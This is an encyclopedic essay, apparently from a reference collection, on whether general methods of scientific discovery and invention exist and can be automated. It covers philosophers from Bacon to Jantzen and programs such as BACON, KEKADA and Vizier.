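# General methods of invention and discovery, and whether they can be automated

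## What a general method of discovery would be

A general method of discovery is a procedure for finding new results that works in many unrelated fields without anyone rebuilding it for each one. Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton all claimed to have one. According to *Discovery, logic of* (Nickles 1998), they meant a step-by-step procedure for generating new truths, so reliable that following it correctly was the best justification a claim could have. By the mid-nineteenth century, writers on science were settling for the looser method of guessing a hypothesis and testing what follows from it. Interest in the older idea revived in the late 1950s, partly because of computers. A machine can run any procedure that someone writes down exactly enough, and a machine that ran a general method of discovery could speed up research in many fields.

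### Discovery and invention

Discovery is finding out what is true, and invention is making something that works. Patent law has to distinguish the two sharply, and the European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* illustrate the difference with an example. Finding that a known material can withstand mechanical shock is a discovery, which can't be patented, but a railway sleeper made of that material is an invention and may well be patentable.

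In practice, discovery and invention overlap. Inventors can rarely design a fundamentally new product from known principles alone, according to *Discovery and Invention*, because theory seldom answers all the design questions that arise. The Wright brothers are the standard example. Their 1900 glider produced less lift than their calculations predicted, so they built wind tunnels and tested between 80 and 200 wing shapes. They found that the accepted value for the coefficient of lift was wrong, as the psychologist Gary Bradshaw describes in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*. The Wrights made this discovery about air because they wanted to build a machine that flew.

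A deeper reason to treat discovery and invention together is that both are also searches through a problem space, which is the set of all candidate solutions to a problem and the moves that lead from one candidate to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* gives the example of a chess problem, where the candidates are all possible arrangements of pieces on the board. For a scientist, they might be all the equations that could fit a set of measurements. For the early aeroplane builders, they were combinations of wing number, wing shape, wingspan, tail position, propellers and other features. Bradshaw estimated that these came to billions of designs, hardly any of them airworthy.

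One remaining difference between invention and discovery is that an inventor can often stop at a solution that is good enough. The Wrights needed a wing that would lift a 45-kilo glider and an 80-kilo pilot, and once they had one, they had no reason to look for the best possible wing. A physicist who wants to know the coefficient of lift needs the correct value.

### Three claims that go by the same name

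Somebody who believes in a general method of discovery may mean only that good advice raises a researcher's chances of success. The mathematician George Polya took this view in *Mathematical Discovery*. In his earlier book *How to Solve It*, he set out to study "the methods and rules of discovery and invention" (quoted in Nightingale's *How to Solve It and by It I Mean Anything*), and he gave readers questions to ask when stuck, such as whether the problem can be broken into parts or whether they can solve a related one. Such questions are heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search on average but do not guarantee a solution.

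Leibniz defined a perfect method as one where we can foresee, and even prove, that following it will get us what we want. Polya compared the search for such a method to the search for the philosopher's stone. He thought of problem solving as a practical art like swimming, which people learn by imitation and practice. So his advice to "solve a related problem" helps people who can already tell which problems are related. Heuristics can also mislead. Early aeroplane builders followed the rule that more is better, which led an English inventor named Phillips to build a craft with about 196 wings. Turbulence from the front wings spoiled the airflow over those behind.

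A bolder claim is that some procedure works without any knowledge of the field, given only a way to produce candidates and a way to score them. Researchers in artificial intelligence call such procedures weak methods. In *A Universal Weak Method*, John Laird and Newell suggested that these may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. But their scheme searches differently depending on how much knowledge of the task is available.

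Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues at Google tested this claim in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* by using a general-purpose optimiser called Vizier to develop chocolate chip cookies. Vizier fits a statistical model to the scores so far and proposes the recipe with the largest expected improvement. Nothing in it is specific to baking, and people mostly use tools like it to tune machine-learning software. Over 144 experiments, it produced recipes with a hint of orange and much less sugar than the classic American cookie. The best cookies averaged 5.4 from Californian tasters on a scale where 5 meant "very good" and 6 "excellent".

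Vizier relied on knowledge of the field more than it seems. The team took the allowed range for each ingredient from published recipes and at first held flour, butter and egg constant. The company's chefs could veto or edit any recipe before baking it, and the team judged this essential to the Californian stage. The measure of success was also weak. The best recipes stood roughly 1 to 3 standard deviations above random ones by the optimiser's own model of the scores, but nobody compared them with what a good pastry chef would have reached in 144 tries.

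The cookies are also an example of transfer, where a method or skill learned in one field helps in another. The optimiser moved from software to baking with little trouble, but the data transferred less well. Kochanski and colleagues gave the optimiser the scores from their Pittsburgh office when they started again in California, and thought afterwards that these may have helped less than they had hoped, since the two sets of tasters disagreed about sugar and cayenne pepper.

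The boldest claim is that a machine can run the procedure unaided, from the problem to the result. This is separate from how many kinds of problem the procedure can handle. A chess program runs unaided but can only play chess. Vizier can be applied to many problems, but it could not bake or taste the cookies, or decide that they were worth improving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics similarly objected that the discovery programs of the 1980s, which found laws in tables of data, could not determine by themselves which data were relevant or what form of law to look for.

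So evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If a course in problem solving makes engineering students better inventors, Polya was right that advice can help, but it remains open whether any procedure could invent without the engineers.

### A loaf of bread, three ways

To illustrate the disadvantage of generality, suppose a baker wants to find the best final rise for a loaf, with the dough and oven settings fixed. She can choose among 20 temperatures, from 3 °C to 60 °C in steps of 3, and 20 times, from 10 to 200 minutes in steps of 10. The problem space has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations, and testing each one means baking and tasting a loaf.

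She could try everything, which would take 400 loaves. She doesn't need to know anything about bread, and if her tasting is consistent, she is certain to find the best of the 400. The same plan would work for hardening steel or dyeing wool.

Or she could use hill climbing, which means starting somewhere, making one small change at a time, keeping each change that helps, and stopping when no small change does. Suppose the best loaf is at 33 °C and 50 minutes, and loaves get steadily worse as either setting moves away from that point. She starts near the middle of the grid, at 30 °C and 100 minutes. Her second loaf, at 110 minutes, is worse, so she tries shorter times. The loaves at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 minutes each improve on the last, but the eighth loaf, at 40 minutes, does not. She then keeps the time at 50 minutes and tries 33 °C, which is better, and 36 °C, which is worse. Two more loaves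 at 33 °C, baked at 40 and 60 minutes, confirm that 50 minutes is still best, bringing the total to 12. If she had started in the worst corner of the grid, at 3 °C and 200 minutes, she would have needed 30.

Real dough is harder to optimize because time and temperature trade off. Yeast works slowly in the cold, and *Mixed Culture of Yeast and Lactic Acid Bacteria for Low-Temperature Fermentation* reports that three strains took between 24 and 38 hours to reach their peak at 15 °C. Suppose that every 3 °C of extra warmth takes 20 minutes off the ideal rise. The best loaf is still at 33 °C and 50 minutes, but at 21 °C the right time is 130 minutes. If a baker who has found that combination tries 24 °C, the dough rises too far, and if she tries 120 minutes, the loaf comes out dense. A cooler or longer rise is also worse. As long as missing the right time harms the loaf more than 3 °C of extra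 warmth improves it, she stops there, four temperature steps short of the best loaf, because she can only improve the loaf by changing time and temperature together. Climbing again from several different starting points would help. Five climbs of a dozen loaves each take about 60 loaves, still far fewer than 400, but she is no longer guaranteed to find the best one.

If she knows what bakers know about yeast, she can rule out 140 combinations before baking anything. Yeast cells die at 55 to 60 °C (Gardiner and Wilson 1998, *The Accidental Scientist*), which eliminates the two hottest settings. Nothing useful will happen within 200 minutes at 15 °C or below, which eliminates five more. She also knows that yeast in dough grows best at 27 to 32 °C, and that commercial bakers usually give the last rise 30 to 60 minutes at 34 to 38 °C (*Effects of sourdough and yeast fermented breads consumption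 on glycaemia*). Allowing for both leaves four temperatures and four times, or sixteen loaves, and she can skip a few of those if she remembers that warmer dough needs less time.

### General and weak, narrow and strong

Her knowledge of yeast is field-specific knowledge, meaning facts, techniques and skills that help in one field and little elsewhere. It was strong enough to cut 400 trials to 16, but it is so narrow that it would not save a steelmaker any. Trying everything is about as general as a method can be, and about as weak. Hill climbing is in between. It works wherever small changes have small effects and somebody can score the results, but it can get stuck short of the best result.

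These methods can be seen as one procedure that does more and more of its testing before it generates a candidate. The simplest version generates a candidate, tests it, and goes on to the next. The baker who rules out 57 °C in her head has done part of the test before making the candidate. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* derives hill climbing and heuristic search by building parts of the test into the step that generates candidates, though the derivation sometimes needed other changes to the program.

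The comparison of 400 loaves with 16 slightly overstates how much knowledge saves, because the baker's count leaves out the trials someone once ran to learn the temperature at which yeast dies. Field-specific knowledge comes largely from other people's past searches. The saving is still real, because every baker since has used the result without repeating the trials.

The early history of the aeroplane shows a weak method failing on a hard problem. Between 1799 and 1905, most builders built a craft, tried to fly it, changed something and tried again. Bradshaw finds that, apart from the Wrights', the distances flown did not improve over that period. A crash, he argues, did not show the builders whether the wings lacked lift, the frame had too much drag or the pilot had made a mistake. The Wrights worked out what each part had to do, set it a numerical target and tested it separately, so one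 bad wing in the wind tunnel ruled out the tens of thousands of designs that used it. Bradshaw draws general principles for inventors from this, and splitting a problem into parts sounds like advice for any field, but the Wrights also relied on knowledge specific to aerodynamics. A known formula for lift let them predict the performance of a full-sized wing from a model a couple of inches long. With only one successful team to study, it is hard to say how much of their success came from the strategy and how much from the formula.

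How weak a method people can use depends on how much time and money each trial takes. Some fields have an automatic check, a quick mechanical test of whether a proposed solution is right or better, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs or a clock that times a piece of software. If our baker's 400 combinations were settings of a computer program, a machine could time all of them in less time than a loaf takes to rise, so trying every one would be sensible. Bread has no such check, and neither do most drugs, bridges or theories of history.

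### What hangs on the answer

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it, and a better general method would raise it in every field at once. If a new laboratory technique doubled the output of a field that does 1 per cent of the world's research, total output would rise by 1 per cent. A general method that made every researcher 5 per cent more productive would add five times as much. In *AI is reinventing the way we invent*, the economist Iain Cockburn says that new methods of invention with wide applications "don't come by very often", and that AI could change the cost of research in many fields if he and his co-authors have guessed right. The gain depends on whether a method can be that broad and still strong enough to matter.

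There are four main views of what a general method of discovery would be. William Whewell in the nineteenth century and Karl Popper in the twentieth held that no rule can produce a new idea, though rules can help to test one. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, held that discovery is problem solving, and that general rules for searching a problem space can do it. Others think invention depends on knowledge of the particular field, so general rules do little for anyone who lacks it. The newest view, which developed alongside machine learning, is that the general method is learning and search, at a large enough scale and with little human knowledge built in.

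## The view that no rule can produce a new idea

Francis Bacon showed how his method worked by asking what heat is. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he listed things that are hot, such as sunlight, flame and fresh horse dung. He then listed similar things that are not hot, such as moonlight, and things that are hot to different degrees. Bacon struck out every property that failed to match the lists, including light, because moonlight is bright but not hot. Motion remained, and he concluded, subject to further experiments, that heat is a restless motion of the small parts of bodies.

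Bacon, like Descartes and Newton, expected his method to prove a result as well as find it, a property the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "probative force". The proof did not have to be absolutely certain. Newton claimed only moral certainty for his results, which is roughly the confidence a sensible person wants before acting.

Bacon's tables can only relate factors that somebody has thought to write down. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, points out that they find regularities among known things but are little help with unknown entities or forces. John Stuart Mill, who drew up similar rules in the nineteenth century, admitted this limit. Bacon could conclude that heat is motion because everyone already had the idea of motion. Nobody could have reached the theory of gravitation or the electromagnetic field with the tables.

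### Whewell's happy thought

William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, divided discovery into three parts in his *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840). The discoverer first has a "happy thought", then binds the known facts together under the new idea. Whewell called this second part colligation, and his example was Kepler bringing the scattered positions of Mars under the idea of an ellipse. During colligation, the discoverer repeatedly uses the idea to look for more exact facts and the facts to define the idea more clearly. The last part is verification, in which the discoverer checks that the idea explains the known facts and predicts new ones. Ideally, it also explains facts previously explained by a separate hypothesis.

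Whewell offered guidance on colligation and verification, but none for the happy thought, which he believed came only to geniuses: "No maxims can be given which inevitably lead to discovery." Still, he compared the lucky accident behind a discovery to the spark that fires a gun somebody has already loaded and aimed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A researcher can prepare by learning the facts and clarifying the concepts, even if nobody can tell her how to bring about the lucky accident. Lucky discoveries are unpredictable, yet people can prepare for them, a tension that Buzzoni's *Serendipity between psychology and logic of scientific discovery* discusses as the "paradox of control."

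The claim about geniuses has held up worst. Newton and Leibniz each invented the calculus, and Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier all contributed to the discovery of oxygen. Ippoliti (2017), in *Scientific Discovery Reloaded*, argues that such coincidences are too common to fit a theory of private inspiration. Researchers who share the same data and theories, and reason in similar ways, will often reach the same result. Whewell could reply that several minds were prepared in the same way. That would preserve the role of the prepared mind, but it would make the individual genius look replaceable.

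### Finding an idea and defending it

A mathematician may reach a theorem through hunches and false starts and then publish a tidy proof that mentions none of them. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, used this contrast to separate the context of discovery, which is how a thinker actually arrives at a result, from the context of justification, which is how anyone can defend it. He left the study of actual thinking to psychologists and limited philosophers to a "rational reconstruction", the chain of reasoning that ought to connect the starting point with the result.

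Many later philosophers took this to mean that finding ideas has no rules. Reichenbach wavered. In the same book he wrote that, beneath a layer of mythology, scientists' way of proceeding matches the principle of induction surprisingly well (Schiemann, *Inductive Justification and Discovery*). By 1951 he denied that logical rules could be used to build a "discovery machine" to replace the genius. He also counted the telescope, the railway and the radio among discoveries. In *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, Schiemann finds this hard to defend, because railways and broadcasting grew out of countless conditions and practical goals that are open to rational analysis.

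Karl Popper wrote that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He held that logic applies in science only to testing ideas, because scientists can deduce predictions from a theory but can't deduce a theory from observations. If all ravens are black, the next one will be black, so a single white raven refutes the claim. But a thousand black ravens don't prove it, because the next one could be white. Popper thought that how scientists come up with theories was a question for psychology.

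Some philosophers answer that discovery is deduction with some of the premises left unspoken. In their example, which Ippoliti reports, a naturalist who already believes that all ravens share a colour needs to see only one black raven to deduce that all of them are black. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain how somebody thought of the unspoken premise.

Popper's case has a simpler weakness. He shows that theories cannot be deduced from data, but some ways of arriving at them could still be better than others. If psychologists found that certain habits led to better ideas, those habits would be rules of discovery in the sense that matters to researchers, even though they came from psychology rather than logic.

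The number of eminent philosophers who agreed with Popper is also weaker evidence for his view than it seems. According to *On the Idea That There is No Logic of Discovery*, the doctrine was becoming standard among German-language philosophers between 1880 and 1930, and Reichenbach, Popper and Hempel all trained under neo-Kantians, whose distinctions already implied it.

### Hempel's objection to a discovery machine

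Carl Hempel gave the clearest reason to think a discovery machine is impossible. Scientific theories usually contain concepts that appear nowhere in the data. A procedure for producing theories would have to invent those concepts, and Hempel did not believe that any mechanical routine, like the one for multiplying whole numbers, could do it. He argued in *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985) that a computer program can use only the concepts in the language its makers gave it.

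The neutrino is a good test of this. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron, and physicists found that these electrons have a continuous range of energies, which seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carries off the difference. No one had detected such a particle, but Pauli could describe it mostly in existing terms, by its mass, momentum and energy. A fixed language limits the ideas a program can express, but those ideas can still include many that nobody has thought of.

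Programs can also posit things that are absent from their data. The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen describes one such method in *Discovery without a 'logic' would be a miracle* (2016). A program given patients' symptoms and diagnoses starts by assuming that symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. If two symptoms occur together more often than this predicts, the program tries adding a hidden cause between them and the diagnosis. It keeps the hidden cause if the better fit to the data outweighs a penalty for the added complexity. Herbert Simon's BACON program did something similar when it assigned unmeasured properties to wires and batteries in arriving at Ohm's law.

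Alai replies that BACON's new properties are little more than names for the regularities that led to them, with no theory of what they are or how they work. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the hidden cause in the medical example. But it is about particular programs, and the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are much harder to reconcile with Hempel's view.

### Hanson's abduction

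In the late 1950s, the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson tried to develop a separate logic for finding hypotheses. He took the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, who used the term "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. Hanson's schema has three steps, shown here with Pauli's problem.

1. Somebody meets a surprising phenomenon. Electrons leave the nucleus with varying energies, though the total energy should stay the same.
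2. The phenomenon would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true. If an unseen particle took a varying share of the energy, the electrons' energies would vary as a matter of course.
3. So there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of type H. Physicists should take an unseen particle seriously.

Step 2 introduces the unseen particle without explaining how anyone would think of it. Anyone who can write down that step has already had the idea. The schema gives Pauli a reason to work on his idea, which is useful, but it could not have given him the idea. Alai, following Larry Laudan and Marcello Pera, classes abduction as a logic of pursuit for this reason. The schema also supports too many hypotheses, since two unseen particles or a new field would remove the surprise equally well. Hanson's main historical example was Kepler's ellipse, but most scholars now reject his reconstruction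 of how Kepler arrived at it.

Some kinds of work consist mostly of choosing among known options. A doctor making a diagnosis usually picks from a list of known diseases, and a schema for picking well may be all she needs. But the schema doesn't work when the disease is new, because it isn't on the list.

### Why philosophers stopped looking

In Laudan's account, philosophers abandoned the logic of discovery mainly because they no longer needed it to justify theories, not just because it was difficult. Bacon's generation had wanted a method of discovery largely because it would also prove what it discovered. During the nineteenth century, philosophers came to think that a theory is justified by predictions that come true, however it was found. Whewell and others added that evidence counts for more if it played no part in suggesting the theory.

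Historians have since found the change less abrupt than Laudan described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers defended testing theories by their consequences throughout the eighteenth century. Laudan conceded that a machine could find regularities among observable things, but, much like Hempel, he also doubted that it could find theories of "deep structure", whose central concepts don't correspond to anything anyone observes.

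The argument that a logic of discovery is redundant may be a good reason for a philosopher of proof to lose interest in it, but not for a laboratory. A drug company would benefit greatly from needing ten candidate molecules per success instead of a thousand, even if it still relied entirely on clinical trials for proof.

### A method without a guarantee

These arguments make a strong case that no procedure is sure to find the true theory of some part of nature. Many theories fit any finite set of observations, so a procedure that starts from observations isn't guaranteed to pick the true one. Whewell denied only that any maxims *inevitably* lead to discovery.

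In mathematics, a guaranteed procedure does exist. A machine can list every possible proof in a formal system in order of length and check each one automatically. If a statement has a proof, the machine will eventually reach it. Jantzen reports a more general result, proved by Kevin Kelly, that if a machine can recognise a suitable hypothesis, some procedure will generate one whenever one exists and will never put forward an unsuitable one. But for any interesting theorem the list of candidate proofs is far too long to search, so the guarantee is of little use on its own.

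A method can also be useful without guaranteeing success. Suppose one in a thousand of a chemist's guesses works, and a rule of thumb raises this to one in a hundred. Most of her guesses will still fail, but she will need about a tenth as many. When philosophers returned to the subject in the 1970s, they mostly defended rules of this kind, and argued about which ones work better and what biases they introduce. Whewell's, Popper's and Hempel's arguments do not count against such rules, because the rules' defenders already admit that they can fail.

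Whether good rules of this kind exist is an empirical question. In *Mechanizing the Search for Explanatory Hypotheses*, Bruce Buchanan objected that defenders of rational discovery had relied on historical examples, which are less convincing than an existence proof. He proposed experimenting with computer programs instead. Observations of scientists at work also give some evidence that there is at least some pattern in how people get ideas. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar found that scientists trying to fix a failed experiment drew analogies from very similar work, while those trying to form a new model drew them from less similar work. Hardly any drew on a radically different field.

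### Jantzen's miracle argument

Jantzen goes much further than the defenders of rules of thumb. He argues that a general logic of discovery must exist, and that scientists already follow it, at least approximately. He means a computable procedure that starts from data and existing theories and produces hypotheses likely to predict new data successfully.

His argument starts from the observation that scientists often explain old facts by introducing new variables, as Pauli did, and succeed in few tries. Suppose they were only guessing at a hypothesis that predicts a single number, such as the mass of the Higgs boson. The prediction counts as right if it falls in some finite interval around the true value. But the range of possible values is infinite, so if intervals of the same length count equally, the proportion of right answers is zero, and success by guessing would be a miracle.

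Scientists prefer simple hypotheses that agree with established theory, rather than picking at random from everything conceivable. Jantzen argues that these preferences must then explain their success, because they cut an infinite space down to a small pool rich in good candidates. Finding the right pool by luck would be as miraculous as finding a good hypothesis by luck. If the preferences hold in every field, they are a general logic of discovery. If each field has its own, something must explain how the fields came by good ones. Jantzen thinks it can only be a more general rule, and behind that a still more general one, until we reach a rule that depends on no field. The only alternative he allows is that human minds do something no computer could compute.

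The zero shows less than it seems to, because it comes from spreading guesses evenly over an infinite line, which no probability distribution can do. Jantzen's premise that scientists succeed in few tries is also doubtful, because the historical record mostly preserves hypotheses that someone thought worth publishing. Builders, for example, worked on aeroplane designs for about a century before the Wrights succeeded.

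The step from field-specific rules to a general rule is weaker still. A field might have found its good rules through long trial and error, with each generation keeping what worked. Trial and error is a general procedure, but a very weak one, and the argument does not require a stronger one. Jantzen would probably object that blind trials could never have got started, but people's first trials were not blind. Evolution had already fitted their senses and habits to the world, and they could begin with easy problems.

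Whewell and Jantzen could also both be right. Whewell denied that there are maxims one person could teach another. Jantzen needs only a computable procedure, which might exist in an expert's brain even if nobody can put it into words. In the 1980s such a procedure was almost useless for automating discovery, because programmers had to write the rules themselves. A program that learns from examples can acquire a procedure that nobody has written down.

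## The view that discovery is problem solving by general rules

Herbert Simon and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to write down a procedure for discovery. From 1978 they built programs that rediscovered laws of physics and chemistry from tables of data. They argued that if ordinary rules for solving problems could do that, discovery needs no theory of its own. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) claimed that scientists use the same general processes as chess players choosing moves, doctors making diagnoses and architects designing houses.

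### Search and recognition

A chess player searches one problem space, the possible positions on the board, but according to Simon's *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, a scientist searches several: possible observations, hypotheses, ways of representing the problem, and sometimes instruments. A search in one space may have to wait for a result in another. For example, scientists could not look for exact laws of heat until someone had built a thermometer.

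The rest of the theory is about recognition. Experts recognize familiar patterns and remember what to do about them, and Simon thought "insight" meant nothing more than this. One of his examples was his own work on word frequencies. About half of the different words in a book occur only once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Simon saw that these fractions are 1/(1 × 2), 1/(2 × 3) and 1/(3 × 4). Their form reminded him of something in a table of integrals, where he found the function he needed to explain the pattern. By his own account, he had first seen the data perhaps eighteen years earlier.

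Experts hardly search when solving familiar problems, because they have strong methods designed for them. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, pointed out that such methods can't exist yet for an entirely new area. A scientist there has to work like a novice, by trial and error, using weak methods that assume little about the subject. So on their view, general rules matter most where science is most original. The extent to which this is true depends on how new the area is, since a researcher with a new problem can often borrow methods from an older, related one.

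One of the weak methods they relied on is means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current candidate with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies an operation that reduces differences of that kind. Suppose a wing lifts 100 kilos, but the glider and pilot weigh 125. The difference is 25 kilos of lift, and a larger wing reduces it. The larger wing also weighs more, so a smaller difference remains, and the solver works on that next. The method needs a list of which operations reduce which differences, and without one it is little better than searching at random.

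### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley's program BACON, named after Francis Bacon, looks for a quantity that never changes. It has three basic rules for columns of numbers:

- If a column has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.
- If two columns rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one column rises as the other falls, multiply them.

The program then treats each new column exactly like the original data, so it can combine its own results.

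Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, which is the time it takes to complete an orbit. The table below gives D in units of the Earth's distance and P in years. The periods and the distances for the first three planets are modern values from *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Jupiter's distance is the figure Kepler had from the astronomer Tycho Brahe, as given in *Models of Scientific Discovery* (Heeffer).

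| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.281 | 1.000 |

1. D and P rise together, so BACON divides them. D/P is not constant, because it falls from 1.607 to 0.439.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This rises from 0.622 to 2.281.
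3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those and gets D³/P². This is the same in every row, to three decimal places.

The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law. The constant of proportionality is 1 only because of the units.

This run makes the law look easier to find than it was. Anyone who suspected a ratio of powers could find the law in at most nine trials, by dividing D, D² or D³ by P, P² or P³. Yet Kepler worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years. He thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation, and came back to it on 15 May.

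BACON has other rules for harder cases. To find the gas law, it varies the pressure p while holding the amount of gas and the temperature fixed, and finds that pressure times volume, pV, stays constant. It repeats this at other temperatures T and finds that pV/T is constant, then varies the amount of gas. Each law it finds becomes one row of data for the next search.

Another rule lets BACON assign hidden properties to objects. In one experiment, a stretched spring pulls two blocks towards each other, and the program is given their accelerations. The ratio of the accelerations is 1.20 for blocks A and B and 0.80 for A and C, so BACON assigns these numbers to B and C. For B and C together, the ratio is 0.667, which is 0.80 divided by 1.20. One number per block now predicts the ratio for every pair, and physicists call that number mass. BACON started without a concept of mass, although its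 programmers had given it the rule for inventing such properties.

### Clean data and the right variables

Critics objected that the programmers had done the hard part. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law from three imaginary planets with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27, and its makers admitted that they had chosen these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer shows that the formula P = (11D² + 85D − 36)/60 fits them just as well. Some formula of this type will pass through almost any three points, so the program needed more planets to tell the two formulas apart. At a distance of 16, for example, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69.

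The 1981 paper used all six planets known to Kepler, but its numbers are suspicious too. For every planet except the Earth, the distance fits the law to within one part in 100,000, far better than astronomers could measure in Kepler's time. It looks as if someone used the law to calculate the distances from the periods. This matters little for Kepler's law, because real data also work. Kepler's own figure for Saturn's distance makes the constant almost 1 per cent too low, which is within the error of about 1.5 per cent that one version of BACON accepted.

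The choice of data matters a great deal for the law of refraction, which BACON also "rediscovered". The true law says that when light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is constant. For many centuries the standard data were Ptolemy's. In his table for air and water that ratio varies between 1.25 and 1.34, while a simple quadratic formula fits all eight rows perfectly, because Ptolemy, or a later editor, had smoothed the figures so that each increase in the angle in water is half a degree smaller than the one before. A program that looked for the simplest formula in this table would have found a false law. BACON's data were more accurate and already expressed as sines.

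The people who found the law of refraction also put much of their work into choosing what to compare. Kepler drew a diagram of light entering water, tested eleven ratios between lengths in it, and rejected each one using geometry or observations. The correct ratio was in the same diagram, but he never tried it. Heeffer thinks Kepler found his third law in a similar way, by taking proportions from geometry and music and checking them against the data.

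This is a good reason to doubt that BACON shows how Kepler thought. But proposing ratios and testing them is also a search through a problem space, and Heeffer accepts that part of Simon's theory. He rejects the idea that scientists generally start from a table of numbers and derive a law from it.

### Evidence from people

Simulations like BACON were one of four kinds of evidence Simon offered. He also relied on detailed histories of particular discoveries, such as Frederic Holmes's account of the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. These histories show scientists searching, guessing and following up surprises. But Simon acknowledged that they cover scientists of the first rank, and that unproductive ones "haven't been much studied". If unproductive scientists search the same way, the histories don't explain why the others succeed.

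Laboratory experiments supplied more evidence. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes a study in which 14 people, college students according to Simon, received Kepler's distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. Records of their reasoning show that they mostly tried one type of function after another, using rules similar to BACON's. In other experiments, students working alone or in pairs rediscovered how certain genes control others, which the French biologists Jacob, Monod and Lwoff had first worked out.

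The Kepler experiment is good evidence that fitting a law to numbers takes no special genius. We can infer less from it about the rest of Kepler's work, because the students knew there was a function to find and someone had already picked out the right two columns of data for them.

### KEKADA and the use of surprise

BACON also does not choose what to measure. The program KEKADA, which simulates Krebs's research, was an attempt to fill this gap. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science calls the earliest computer models of discovery "too simple to capture the gist" of it, and considers the work on Krebs the first detailed simulation of experimental discovery.

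The program KEKADA builds its investigations around unexpected results. Before each experiment it sets a range for the expected outcome, for example that liver tissue will produce urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units. If the rate is 20, the program sets aside its current task to investigate. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe its main strategies. It can try to make the effect larger, split the process into stages and test each one, check whether similar substances have the same effect, remove ingredients one at a time, or look for another unexpected result that might be related.

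One run began with the finding that a substance called ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue.

1. KEKADA tried to enlarge the effect and failed. It then tested other amino acids, the class of substances that ornithine belongs to, and found that they also produced ammonia.
2. It had three possible reactions on file that might explain this. It tested one on alanine, which is cheap and reactive, and found that the results fitted a reaction with oxygen.
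3. It went on to other amino acids. Glutamic acid gave less of one expected product, a keto acid, than the others did.
4. The program suspected that a side reaction was using up the keto acid, and added arsenite to block it. It expected the amount of ammonia to stay the same, but the ammonia increased.
5. It eventually guessed that something was consuming ammonia as well. When it combined ammonia with glutamic acid, the result was glutamine, a substance that nobody in Krebs's time had known to play a part in metabolism.

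A person typed in the result of each experiment, so the run tests only how well KEKADA chose and interpreted experiments. The program did this for varied problems, including the structure of alcohol and the production of an electric current by a magnet. Kulkarni and Simon report that 28 of its 43 rules are not specific to any field.

That count makes KEKADA look more general than it is. The rule "check whether similar substances do the same thing" isn't specific to any field, but it is useless without a list of similar substances. KEKADA could get from ornithine to glutamic acid because its programmed knowledge classed both as amino acids. Kulkarni and Simon also concluded that it would not make a good experimental scientist, partly because real ones use many more rules.

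### Programs that found something new

Simon's remaining kind of evidence was new discoveries by programs, which he called "all too rare". They are also the best answer to the complaint about clean data, because no one can tailor data to fit an unknown law.

Valdes-Perez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, lists several programs that have contributed to research. Meta-DENDRAL found rules for how certain steroid molecules break apart, which a chemistry journal published in 1976. Graffiti generated conjectures about networks, and a mathematician later proved one of them and published the proof. Valdes-Perez's own program, MECHEM, contributed a result in chemistry. TETRAD, which searches observational data for causes, improved on some published causal models.

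He also thought it unfair to complain that the programs were given the right variables, because every scientist starts from problems that others have partly solved, and nobody dismisses a co-author for having had help. This is a reasonable defence of the programs as tools. It gives weaker support to the claim that a machine could do all the work, since choosing the variables may take the longest.

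The examples also give only limited support to the idea of general rules. Meta-DENDRAL, Graffiti and MECHEM each worked in a single field, and only TETRAD was built to work on data from any field. Valdes-Perez recommended putting usefulness before generality, and conceded in 1996 that no program had yet solved a major scientific problem.

Later programs became much better at BACON's task. Khalili and Bouchachia (2021), in *Toward Building Science Discovery Machines*, report that an algorithm by Udrescu and Tegmark, which combined a neural network with techniques inspired by physics, recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The best earlier program had recovered 71. Khalili and Bouchachia also say that BACON, like AM and Eurisko, two programs that searched for mathematical concepts, owed much of its success to how its makers had encoded the knowledge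 it used.

### General principles from the Wright brothers

Bradshaw, one of the authors of BACON, later looked for general rules in invention, and he turned the Wright brothers' approach into six principles:

1. Identify the functions that the invention must perform.
2. Say how well it must perform each of them.
3. Develop a part that meets each requirement.
4. Test each part separately from the whole.
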